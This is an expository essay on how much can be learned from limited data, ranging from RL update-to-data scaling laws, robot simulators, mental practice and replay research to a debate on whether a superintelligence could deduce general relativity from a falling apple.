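When a learner can collect new observations, it has to decide how much to study the ones it has before collecting more. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured this trade-off for programs that learn values like $Q$ by acting and storing what happens. They worked with 12 simulated control tasks and varied $\sigma$, the number of times the program updates its parameters for each new observation. The number of observations it needed to reach a given score followed

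$$D = D_{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the experiments. More updates per observation shrink the second term but do not reduce $D_{\min}$, the minimum number of observations needed.

Suppose, using invented constants, that $D_{\min}$ is 100,000 observations, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and a learner that makes one update per observation needs 300,000 observations.

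| Updates per observation | Observations needed | Total updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 241,000 | 483,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 8 | 171,000 | 1,370,000 |
| 16 | 150,000 | 2,400,000 |
| No limit | 100,000 | No limit |

Going from one update per observation to 16 halves the number of observations needed but takes eight times as many updates in total. If an observation costs as much as ten updates, four updates per observation is the cheapest option in the table; if it costs as much as a hundred, 16 is cheapest. A team with a fragile robot should therefore run many more updates on each observation than a team whose data come from a fast computer game.

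The formula also predicted results that Rybkin and colleagues had left out when fitting it. But the number of updates in their experiments varied by only about a factor of 16, so $D_{\min}$ is an extrapolation. Like the floor for a language model, it depends on the method. It also changes with the score the learner has to reach.

Simply raising the number of updates can make a program worse. It may overfit its stored observations, which mostly come from earlier versions of its policy, and so misjudge the situations that the new policy leads to. The network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new targets. It needs this ability because the program calculates each target value from its own estimates of later values, which change as it learns.

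Rybkin and colleagues reduced both problems by using fewer stored observations in each update and a lower learning rate as the number of updates rose. The formula holds only with such adjustments. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) examines how to divide computing power between more updates and a larger network, a question Rybkin and colleagues left open.

### Simulators built from physics

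When engineers already know the physics, they can build it into a simulator instead of learning everything from data. Once they have measured the mass and length of a robot's leg and the strength of its motors, a program can use the laws of motion to calculate how the leg swings. It can calculate the robot's movements far faster than a real robot could make them.

The robotics company Skild AI used such a simulator, NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, to teach a humanoid robot to play football. According to Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the policy's only objective was to score, and it played against recent versions of itself. For the first few simulated months it could barely walk. Later it learned to get up after a fall, dribble past a defender and shield the ball, without being rewarded separately for these skills. After 140 simulated years, Skild AI transferred the policy to a real robot and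 had it play a match. Collecting that much practice in the real world would take 1,000 robots about seven weeks of nonstop play.

No one had to record those 140 years of football, but the simulator depended on earlier observations. Physicists had established the laws of motion by experiment, and somebody had to measure the robot or take its measurements from the manufacturer. A mistake in such a measurement affects every simulated game. Suppose a robot slides to a stop from 3 metres a second. Its stopping distance is

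$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ measures the friction between its feet and the floor, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. With a friction of 0.8, it stops in 0.57 metres. If the real floor has a friction of 0.5, it needs 0.92 metres. A policy could practise on the simulated floor for another century without learning this, but a single slide on the real floor would reveal it.

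Some companies reduce such errors by building simulators from measurements of the places where robots will work. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes turning real robots, rooms and interactions into many simulated variations of the same task. Developers get more use from each real observation because they can move the simulated objects or change the lighting without another visit. But building a simulator that captures the properties on which success depends takes a lot of labour, as Lorica (2026) points out in *I changed my mind about world models*.

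Skild AI's account shows that simulated practice can carry over to a real humanoid robot, but it gives no success rate for the robot's play, so it is hard to say how much of the skill transferred. World Labs reports that robots that do well in lab demonstrations still struggle to work reliably elsewhere, because objects shift, clutter builds up, the light changes and no two physical contacts are quite the same. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder also considers reliability a weakness of current robot models. Vedder expects the solution to come from practice in traditional physics simulators built from real scenes, followed by a return to the real world.

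## What do people learn by thinking, imagining and resting?

People can also practise by imagining what would happen if they acted. A driver who finds a fallen branch on the road can picture several ways round it and choose one before turning the wheel. In the review *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), the psychologist Lombrozo calls this "learning by thinking", in which the learner gains new knowledge or a new ability without new outside input. The review covers four kinds: explanation, simulation, analogy and reasoning.

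### Four kinds of thinking

Students who explain a text to themselves while studying it learn more than students who don't. The first study of this effect only observed that good students explained more than poor ones, so ability could have caused the difference in learning. Later researchers told some students to explain and compared them with control groups. Explaining still helped, most of all on problems that went beyond the material.

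To study simulation, researchers gave people thought experiments about force and motion. Some prompted answers that agree with Newton's laws, while others prompted the common mistaken belief that a moving object carries a supply of force that gradually runs out. Many participants contradicted themselves, and afterwards they were less likely to make the mistake. Lombrozo's explanation is that they noticed the contradiction and tried to resolve it.

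Most experiments on analogy don't isolate the effect of thinking, because the researchers supply the analogy, which is new information. One study of comparison came closer to isolating it. People looked at two sets of robots, and those who listed the similarities and differences were more likely than a control group to discover a subtle rule that separated the sets.

In one experiment, people judged arguments about logic problems without knowing that some were their own from earlier in the session. They rejected about two-thirds of their own invalid arguments and a smaller share of their valid ones, so a second look can improve a person's answers.

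In all these experiments, someone told the participants how to think, which is a small form of outside help. A student working alone has to guess that explaining is worth the effort.

How thinking can teach people anything is an old puzzle. Lombrozo's answer is that people hold much of their knowledge in a form they can't use for the task at hand, and thinking converts it into one they can. For example, the Roman numerals XLIII and XLVII contain the same information as 43 and 47, but the multiplication method taught in schools works only on the Arabic numerals. Like self-play, thinking adds usable information but no Shannon information.

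Reasoning is the clearest case of learning by thinking. Suppose that everyone loves anyone who loves someone, and that Sarah loves Taylor Swift. It follows that Donald Trump loves Kamala Harris, though hardly anybody sees this at once. Since Sarah loves someone, everyone loves Sarah. Everyone therefore loves someone, so everyone loves everyone. Until people work this out, they can't act on the conclusion or tell anyone else.

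The premises are harder to identify when people explain or imagine something. Lombrozo suggests that habits of thought can serve as premises. For example, people tend to prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, so a patient with a rash and a fever will probably suspect one illness before two. Evolution and experience have shaped such habits, so there is reason to expect them to be right fairly often. The conclusions therefore also depend on earlier observations, even if the person doesn't know what those were.

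Lombrozo gives the example of a child who checks inside a shoe before putting it on, only because the rest of the family does. When asked why, the child says there might be spiders. If that is the family's reason, the child has learned something true and useful by answering. Otherwise, the child has made up a false belief that feels the same, and more thinking is unlikely to reveal the difference.

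### Practising in the imagination

Athletes and musicians often rehearse a movement in their minds without making it. Psychologists call this mental practice or motor imagery, and they have studied it for almost a century. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, usually express its benefit as an effect size:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{1} - \bar{x}_{2}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average scores of the people who practised and of a comparison group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of scores within the groups. Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

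The best-known meta-analysis is by Driskell, Copper and Moran (1994). Frank and Schack (2017), in *The Representation of Motor (Inter)action, States of Action, and Learning*, give its effect sizes as 0.53 for mental practice and 0.78 for physical practice. By these figures, imagining a movement gives about two-thirds of the benefit of making it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who practised mentally did better than 70% of the comparison group, compared with 78% for physical practice.

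That estimate is probably too high. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't, so a meta-analysis of published work tends to overstate the benefit of mental practice. *Sport psychology and performance meta-analyses* (Lochbaum, Stoner and colleagues, 2022) reports that an earlier meta-analysis, from 1983, found an effect size of 0.48, with larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

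*Does mental practice still enhance performance?* (Toth, McNeill and colleagues, 2020) repeated the 1994 analysis on 37 newer studies and corrected for this bias. *Effects of Psychological Interventions to Enhance Athletic Performance* (Reinebo, Alfonsson and colleagues, 2023) covered only athletes competing at regional or university level and above, then excluded non-randomised trials and results based on someone's opinion of the performance. *Stroke Neurorehabilitation and the Role of Motor Imagery Training* (2026) pooled 11 randomised trials that added imagery to stroke patients' usual therapy and measured how well the patients could use an arm and hand.

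| Analysis | Participants | Effect before checks | Effect after checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toth and colleagues | Mixed | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Reinebo and colleagues | Competitive athletes | 0.75 | Not statistically significant |
| *Stroke Neurorehabilitation* | Stroke patients | 0.25 | 0.08 (not statistically significant) |

An effect of 0.26 means that the average person who practised mentally would do better than about 60% of the comparison group. The athletes' result is weaker evidence against mental practice than it looks, because removing studies makes any effect harder to detect. Still, the benefit shrank or became uncertain under each of these checks. Nobody appears to have applied the same correction to the 1994 figure for physical practice, so the two-thirds ratio is unreliable too.

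The newest analysis of athletes, *The Effects of Imagery Practice on Athletes’ Performance* (2025), is more favourable. It concludes that imagery improves performance and works better when combined with other psychological training. But when the researchers looked at sports separately, they found a benefit only for tennis and football players. They recommend about ten minutes of imagery three times a week for 100 days, though this is only a rough guide because the studies they compared also differed in other ways.

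It is still unclear whether imagery adds anything to physical practice. Jiménez Díaz, Morera-Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Práctica mental, física o combinada en el desempeño y aprendizaje motor*, measured how much each group improved from its own starting level, which gives larger numbers than comparing groups. The gain was 1.75 for physical practice, 0.80 for mental practice, 1.78 for both combined and 0.18 for no practice. By contrast, *The effects of imagery interventions in sports* found that combining the two was more effective than physical practice alone. A tired or injured player probably loses little by imagining some of the repetitions.

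Imagining exercise can make people stronger. In one four-week experiment, volunteers who repeatedly contracted the muscle that moves the little finger sideways became 30% stronger. Those who only imagined contracting it became 22% stronger, and those who did neither became 3.7% stronger. Imagined effort isn't expected to enlarge a muscle, so the researchers concluded that the brain had learned to send it a stronger signal. *Elderly may benefit more from motor imagery training in gaining muscle strength* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2023) describes this experiment and pools 25 studies of the kind. The pooled effect was 1.10 in favor of imagery over no exercise and 0.38 in favor of physical training over imagery. Doing both was no better than physical training alone. In all of these studies, the people measuring strength knew who had trained, which may have inflated the effects.

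Beginners have less experience to use when they imagine a movement. A golfer who imagines a putt must also imagine where the ball goes, and will imagine it going where they expect. Frank, Kraeutner and colleagues (2023), in *Learning motor actions via imagery*, argue that imagery therefore mostly trains people's expectations about what an action will produce. These expectations improve the movement only if the person has already learned, by moving, which muscle commands produce which results. Frank and colleagues predict that imagery shouldn't help a true novice, except where the novice can use what they learned from a similar skill.

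An experiment on pressing keys in response to signals supports part of this account. Some signals followed a repeating sequence and others were random. People who only imagined their responses learned the sequence about as well as people who pressed the keys, but only those who pressed the keys also got faster at the random signals. The people who imagined their responses had learned which signal came next, but had not become faster at responding in general.

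The direct evidence about novices is mixed. *Physical practice, mental practice or both* (Jiménez Díaz, Chaves Castro and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which mental practice did not help people with no experience of the task. Toth and colleagues, however, examined expertise and did not find that it changed the effect of mental practice. They did find that the effect changed with the length of practice, the type of task and the type of imagery.

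### What the brain does at rest

When a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, fire in an order that matches the route. Later, while the rat rests or sleeps, the same cells often fire in that order again. Neuroscientists call this replay. It resembles the practice in Sutton's Dyna and could serve the same purpose of combining separate experiences before the animal has to make a choice.

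Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, looked for this in 24 people who played a thief robbing buildings. From the entrance, players went left or right into one of two rooms, then chose between two places to look for money. Once they had learned which way paid best, they played several rounds that started inside the rooms. In half of the games, the amounts in the rooms had changed. Players then returned to the entrance and chose left or right again, with no feedback. If the room on the right now paid more, a player could know this only by combining the old memory of where each door led with the new memory of what each room paid.

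Players had three 30-second rests during the middle stage, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers had marked the entrance with a picture of a face and the rooms with pictures of scenes, or the reverse. A program trained on separate scans of each player estimated from this activity whether the player had faces or scenes in mind. Signs of the entrance picture during a rest suggested that the player was remembering the entrance, which hadn't appeared for some time. The researchers ignored the first ten seconds of each rest to avoid traces of what the player had just seen.

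In the games where the amounts had changed, players who showed stronger signs of replaying the entrance during rest were more likely to switch to the better door. The correlation was 0.54 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), compared with −0.13 in the games where nothing had changed. Replay was strongest in the first rest after a change, when the new amounts were most surprising, and declined as players got used to them.

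This is a correlation across people, and the experiment didn't test whether causing or preventing replay changed the choices. More motivated players might both have thought more about the game and chosen better. The comparison with unchanged games makes a general effect of motivation less likely but doesn't rule it out. With only 24 players, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The scanner detected a category of picture rather than a particular memory, and it can't distinguish automatic replay from deliberate planning.

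In a later experiment, reported in *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* (Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues, 2020), 40 people moved around a hidden map of eight images, each worth a different number of points. The researchers changed the points partway through, and later the positions of some images. People who adapted well to such changes replayed more during the task itself, while those who adapted badly replayed more during rest, and replayed the routes they already preferred.

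Eldar and colleagues suggest that replay at rest may prepare a fixed choice, which saves time later but makes the person less flexible. That could fit both experiments, because a prepared choice helps if the change has already happened, as it had for the thieves, but hinders if the change comes afterwards. However, the two tasks differ in many other ways, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

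### Do people learn during ten-second breaks?

A much stronger claim about rest comes from studies of typing. Participants type a short sequence of keys, such as 4-1-3-2-4, with the left hand as fast as they can for ten seconds, rest for ten seconds, and repeat. Researchers compare how fast participants type the last correct sequence before each break and the first correct one after it. In 2019 a group at the US National Institutes of Health reported that nearly all early improvement appeared across the breaks rather than during practice.

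In *Mechanisms of offline motor learning at a microscale of seconds*, Bönstrup, Iturrate and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment online with 389 people. Over the first five rounds, typing speed rose by 1.31 keypresses a second. The breaks accounted for 1.24 of this and the practice for 0.07. They concluded that the brain strengthens a new skill within seconds of stopping, possibly by replaying it.

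The same numbers could arise if people learn only while typing. Suppose someone's skill rises from 3.0 to 3.3 keypresses a second during ten seconds of practice, but tiredness slows their typing by the same amount, so the measured speed stays at 3.0. The tiredness wears off during the break, and the next round begins at 3.3. The whole improvement would appear to come from the break, although all the learning took place during practice.

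Bönstrup and colleagues had cut the practice periods to five seconds, which should have reduced tiredness, and the gains across breaks were just as large. In another test, some people typed a different sequence right after each practice period and others did so ten seconds later. The first group learned slightly more slowly, as one would expect if a fresh memory needs a few seconds to settle, but the two groups had similar gains across breaks.

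The most direct way to test whether people learn during short breaks is to remove the breaks. *Micro-offline gains do not reflect offline learning during early motor skill acquisition* (Das, Karagiorgis and colleagues, 2025) compared people who trained in ten-second periods with breaks to people who trained for the same total time without them, with 85 participants in a laboratory and 358 online. The groups with breaks typed faster during training, but the difference disappeared when everyone took the same test after a three-second countdown. There was still no difference after a five-minute rest. If people had learned during the breaks, the groups with breaks should have done better on these tests.

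Das and colleagues also gave some people sequences that never repeated, so there was no particular sequence to learn. Their typing speed still jumped after each break, about as much as it did for people who practised one sequence throughout. The advantage of practising one sequence appeared during the typing. People with ever-changing sequences slowed down markedly within each ten-second period, while those who practised one sequence slowed much less, probably because learning offset some of the slowing.

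Part of the jump comes from planning. Before starting again, people prepare their first few keypresses, which makes the first sequence unusually fast. When Das and colleagues showed only one key at a time, so that nobody could plan further ahead, the jump shrank but didn't disappear. Planning may also explain why shorter practice periods didn't reduce the gains, since people can plan after five seconds of typing as well as after ten.

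Gupta and Rickard (2026), in *Spaced practice and reactive inhibition have limited or no effects*, found a similar result with longer breaks. Two groups typed the same number of correct sequences, but one had about 17 minutes of breaks in total and the other just over one minute. The group with less rest was clearly slower by the end of training, but after both groups spent 15 minutes doing sums, their speeds on the same test were nearly equal. The group with more rest was ahead by 0.14 in one experiment and 0.15 in the other, which could be chance or a small real benefit.

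Some researchers still argue that people learn during breaks. In *Expert Motor Synergies Emerge Predominantly Offline During Early Skill Learning* (2026), Kistler, Fakhreddine and colleagues filmed 20 people's fingers with a high-speed camera as they practised pressing keys. With practice, separate keypresses merged into smooth combinations of up to five. Movement patterns changed almost twice as much across breaks as during practice, and the people whose patterns changed most across breaks also improved most. Once learned, the combinations didn't deteriorate within a practice period or over the session, which Kistler and colleagues take as evidence against tiredness as the explanation.

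This is a richer measurement, but it doesn't resolve the objection. All 20 people trained with breaks on a single sequence, so the study couldn't show what would have happened without breaks or with nothing to learn. The checks for tiredness covered the period after people had mastered the sequence, but the disputed gains come earlier. Kistler and colleagues also found some combinations mainly at the start of practice periods, and suggest these may reflect planning.

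Brain studies haven't settled the matter. Kistler and colleagues cite an experiment in which disturbing monkeys' brain activity during short rests reduced their gains. But in people, magnetic stimulation of one area involved in planning movements made no difference, according to *Interleaved premotor rTMS does not affect motor sequence learning* (2026). In *Neural substrates related to memory consolidation of learning multiple motor sequences*, Yoon, Caraballo and Kim (2026) scanned 25 people who were learning four sequences at once. They found no sign of any particular sequence in the hippocampus during the breaks, but they found none during the typing either, so their method may have been unable to detect it.

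On present evidence, seconds-long breaks during a simple typing task help people show what they have learned but probably add little to it. This conclusion doesn't extend to sleep, or to learning facts and vocabulary, where many experiments have found that people remember more if they spread their study out.

### Thinking without feedback

People often don't notice how little they know until they try to use that knowledge. Lombrozo describes experiments in which people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and microwave ovens. After trying to explain how the device worked, they realised that they understood it less well than they had thought. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. These people learned something true about themselves without any outside help, but to find out how a zip works, most of them would have to look at one or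 ask somebody.

Experience doesn't always cure overconfidence. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent his career studying the errors of experts and Gary Klein spent his studying their successes, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The field must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had a long time to learn them with good feedback. Firefighters often meet both conditions, because burning buildings behave in fairly regular ways and a wrong guess soon becomes obvious, but people who pick individual stocks or forecast politics many years ahead don't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts can feel equally sure in either case, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

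People can fail to learn a great deal even when their feedback is exact. Professional Go players always knew who had won, but their opening moves hardly improved until strong Go programs arrived.

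## Could new science be derived from evidence already in hand?

Scientists can miss a discovery in results they have already published. The information scientist Don Swanson found one in 1986 by reading medical papers. Some described Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow too much in the cold. They reported that patients often had unusually thick blood and that their platelets, the cells that start clots, clumped together too easily. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. The two sets of papers rarely cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome.

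Reading made this idea plausible but couldn't show that it was true. The effect of fish oil might have been too small to matter, or thick blood might have been a result of the syndrome rather than a cause. In 1989 doctors reported a small controlled trial in which fish oil helped patients whose syndrome had no known cause, but not those who had it because of another disease.

Researchers call this method literature-based discovery. Its main difficulty is choosing among the possible links, since 10,000 medical topics form about 50 million pairs and most of them yield no discovery. AI systems can search far more papers than Swanson could. One system, given only introductory information about a microbiology problem, suggested a way genes might move between bacteria that matched findings a human team had not yet published. As with fish oil, it took experiments to show that the suggestion was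 right.

### An ideal reasoner and a falling apple

Swanson combined facts that others had already stated. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a much bolder claim in 2008 in *That Alien Message*, a short story that also makes an argument. In the story, people are far more intelligent than in our world, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture. The picture arrives at about one bit a second over seven weeks, which adds up to half a megabyte. After years of analysis, people are left with two theories, that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton.

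Ten years after the first picture, a second one starts to arrive, and its first 128 bits rule out the cellular automaton. The third picture forces a major change to the equations, but by the fifth, researchers know almost exactly what to expect. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in the available data. He argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third webcam frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

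Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can learn. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But halving is powerful, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick one possibility out of a million, and a single photograph contains millions of bits. The ideal in this argument is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. It would take infinite computing power, so no real machine could carry it out. Each hypothesis starts with a probability that halves with every bit added to its program. For two theories $A$ and $B$ with programs of $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ bits, the odds after seeing data $D$ are

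$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = 2^{\ell_B - \ell_A} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

If $A$ is ten bits longer than $B$, it starts about 1,000 to 1 behind. It catches up after ten yes-or-no results that $A$ predicts with certainty and $B$ gives a 50% chance. If both theories predict the data equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however much data arrives. So the size of a photograph is a poor guide to what anyone can learn from it. Only the parts that the theories predict differently count as evidence between them. In the story, too, ten years of brilliant analysis left two possible theories, and about two minutes of new data decided between them.

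### What a few pictures leave open

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal disputes Yudkowsky's claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Titotal accepts that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames, such as that objects exist, that space has three dimensions and that things can accelerate. But frame 2,001 adds very little to the first 2,000, and none of them shows why the apple accelerates. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about $10^{25}$ times as massive as anything in the picture.

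Newton's theory also implies that apples attract each other, but no webcam could show it. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart in empty space, would each move about a nanometre in ten seconds, roughly ten times the width of an atom. (The post gives a figure ten times smaller because it uses the force in newtons as the acceleration.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it. Measuring the attraction between objects took a deliberate experiment, for which Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment with a 160-kilogram ball and shield it from the wind.

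Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, which means that the available data fit more than one theory. Suppose one theory says that the Earth's pull is the same at every height, and another says that it weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre. If both give the same pull where the apple starts, their predictions after it has fallen a distance $h$ differ by about

$$\frac{h^2}{3R}$$

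where $R$ is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. For a fall of 2 metres, the difference is 0.2 micrometres. If one pixel covers a millimetre, that is a five-thousandth of a pixel. With random errors of about one pixel, it would take some 25 million falls to average them down to that size, and air resistance would still hide the difference, because it is a systematic error.

The Moon's orbit shows which of the two theories is right. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is. If the pull were just as strong there, the Moon would have to circle the Earth in about 11 hours to stay at that distance. If the pull weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should take about 27 days, which it does. Anyone can observe this without special equipment, but nobody could work it out from the apple alone.

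### Can a preference for simple theories fill the gap?

The best replies to titotal rely on the other part of the formula, the length of each theory. One commenter pointed out that general relativity also predicts Newton's law of attraction, as a very close approximation, so observing that law is no evidence for Newton's theory over Einstein's. Treating Newton's theory as the default is an assumption. A reasoner that knew the geometry of curved spaces as well as we know that of flat ones might find general relativity about as simple as Newton's theory.

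titotal replied that a programmer who wanted to simulate an apple would use neither theory, because a constant acceleration gives the same result with less code. The commenter answered that this confuses a theory that is easy to calculate with one that is short to state. Physicists consider their theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together elegant, although nobody knows how to solve its equations in general. titotal then conceded that general relativity might count as simpler for someone who already knew what Einstein knew, but not for someone with only three pictures. The commenter chose not to defend the claim about three pictures.

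Another reply was that the laws of physics must allow apples, cameras and AI developers to exist. A world with only Newton's mechanics might have no stable chemistry, and so no apples. titotal answered that both pictures in the post were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity. But such programs are probably much longer than the laws of physics, and somebody had to write them. A very capable reasoner might therefore consider the programmer's world as well as the program, though it would have to guess far more from the same pictures.

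A theory must also explain how its laws lead to these particular pixels. That means describing a camera, a planet and an apple, which probably takes far more bits than the laws do. One commenter expected an ideal reasoner to prefer more complicated laws if they made this description shorter. Another thought the description could still fit into a few megabytes. A commenter also cited an estimate, attributed to Yudkowsky, that the laws of physics take about 500 bits. Even a thousand additional facts of that length would take only about 60 kilobytes, so counting bits does not rule out Yudkowsky's claim. It does not support the claim either, because most of the bits in a photograph of an apple have no bearing on which theory of gravity is true.

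Whether Yudkowsky is right depends on what it means to consider a hypothesis. A mathematician could write down the equations of general relativity without ever seeing an apple fall, so a superintelligence could certainly include them among its hypotheses. But three frames of a falling apple would give it no reason to rank those equations above Newton's, and any confidence in them would have to come from a preference for simple laws.

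That preference has worked very well in physics, but we know this only from centuries of observations. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, suggest that physics has simple laws partly because events at different scales often have little effect on each other, so physicists could study one scale at a time. In much of chemistry and biology the scales can't be separated, and there may be no simple theory to find.

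Yudkowsky has also rejected weak evidence for the claim about superintelligence. In a LessWrong discussion, *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, someone cited a program that had found physical laws in data. Silas Barta objected that its developers had told it to look for conserved quantities in a situation they had picked because that would work, and added that noticing the right hypothesis is most of the mental work. Yudkowsky agreed that the program's success did not support the claim.

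### What Einstein had to work with

General relativity is a good historical test because Einstein developed it between 1907 and 1915, mostly by thinking about existing results. One of these was that all objects fall at the same rate. In Newton's theory, an object has an inertial mass $m_i$, which determines how hard it is to accelerate, and a gravitational mass $m_g$, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Its acceleration is

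$$a = \frac{m_g}{m_i}\, g$$

where $g$ is the strength of gravity at that place. Newton's pendulum experiments showed that the two masses are equal to within one part in 1,000, and by Einstein's time Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to one part in a billion. Newton's theory allows the masses to be equal but gives no reason why they should be.

Einstein also had his 1905 theory of special relativity, which says that light has the same speed for every observer who moves steadily. It explained why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that light supposedly travelled in. Hendrik Lorentz explained the result too, according to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, by keeping the ether and proposing that objects moving through it shrink just enough to make that motion undetectable. Lorentz's mature theory used the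 same equations as Einstein's, so no measurement could decide between them. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's version because it needed no undetectable ether and led to a new theory of gravity.

In 1907 Einstein realised that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Conversely, someone in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would see all dropped objects fall at the same rate, as on Earth. Einstein proposed that no experiment inside a small lift can distinguish acceleration from gravity. This equivalence principle explains why inertial and gravitational mass are equal. It also implies that gravity bends light, because a beam crossing an accelerating lift follows a curved path as seen from inside.

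Finally, astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and the pull of the other planets did not account for all of it. The unexplained part was 43 arcseconds a century, or about a hundredth of a degree. General relativity predicts an extra turn in each orbit of

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a\,(1-e^2)}$$

$G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the Sun's mass, $c$ is the speed of light, $a$ is half the long axis of Mercury's orbit, and $e$ measures how far the orbit is from a circle. The formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. Astronomers and physicists had already measured everything in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

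Without observations of Mercury's orbit, the evidence would have left general relativity with at least one serious rival. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a mathematically simpler theory of gravity that also agreed with special relativity and made all objects fall at the same rate. The table gives the predictions in arcseconds, with a minus sign for a turn in the opposite direction.

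| Measurement | Newton | Nordström | General relativity | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's extra turn per century | 0 | −7 | 43 | 43 |
| Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge | 0 or 0.87 | 0 | 1.75 | About 1.75 |

Newton's theory predicts that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 0.87 arcseconds if gravity pulls on light as it does on matter. Nobody had measured this bending in 1915. Arthur Eddington and colleagues measured it during the solar eclipse of 1919, and later measurements agreed with Einstein much more precisely. In 1915 a careful reasoner could already have preferred general relativity to these two rivals, but could not have ruled out that unseen matter near the Sun disturbed Mercury's orbit. The bending of starlight made that explanation much less attractive, because such matter would not have caused it.

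### Was there too little data for induction?

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses this history to argue that today's language models could not have invented general relativity. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds general patterns in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction proposes a new explanation for a surprising fact. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct in 1907, because Newton's theory was so accurate. Astronomers had even attributed the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit to a hidden planet they called Vulcan. Deduction couldn't supply the equivalence principle either, because the principle was itself a premise. Einstein therefore needed abduction, and in Zahavy's view he managed it by imagining physical sensations, which language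 models don't have.

Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably have derived the theory from Einstein's premises. On this view, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, language models can also do a simpler kind of abduction, choosing the best of several known explanations, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease. But they cannot invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) calls language models' general ability at abduction poorly understood and introduces a new test for it.

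Data played a larger role in the history Zahavy recounts than it does in Zahavy's argument. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory in 1913, which Einstein abandoned in 1915 partly because it failed to explain Mercury's orbit. On November 18 of that year, a week before he completed his new equations, he announced that they gave the right answer for Mercury. A number that astronomers had known for decades therefore helped him choose between theories.

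The draft failed partly because of a mistake in the analysis. Grossmann had found almost the right equations in 1913, but he and Einstein rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Correcting this took two years but required no new measurements. Thorough checking of the calculations, by a person or a machine, might have saved much of that time.

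Newton's theory of gravity made few wrong predictions, but it contradicted special relativity. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly over any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Both theories were very successful, and each summarised a huge number of observations. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could spot such a contradiction but points out that it would still have to resolve it.

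Zahavy also argues that a system looking for the shortest description of the data would have added Vulcan to Newton's theory, because curved space makes a theory more complicated before it makes it simpler. But Vulcan's mass and orbit have to be chosen to fit a single number, while general relativity fits that number without adjusting anything. Having to pass through more complicated theories is an obstacle for a learner that improves in small steps, but this is a problem with how the learner searches and doesn't mean the evidence was too weak to support general relativity.

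Zahavy is probably right that statistics on falling objects and planets would not have led to general relativity. The stronger claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of such a step doesn't follow, because people can describe Einstein's lift thought experiment and reason about it in words. The feeling of falling also doesn't reveal whether the equivalence principle applies to light, which Einstein had to assume and Eddington had to check. Zahavy proposes letting AI systems experiment inside learned world models, but this has the same problem, because a simulator trained on everyday scenes has no information about how gravity bends starlight.

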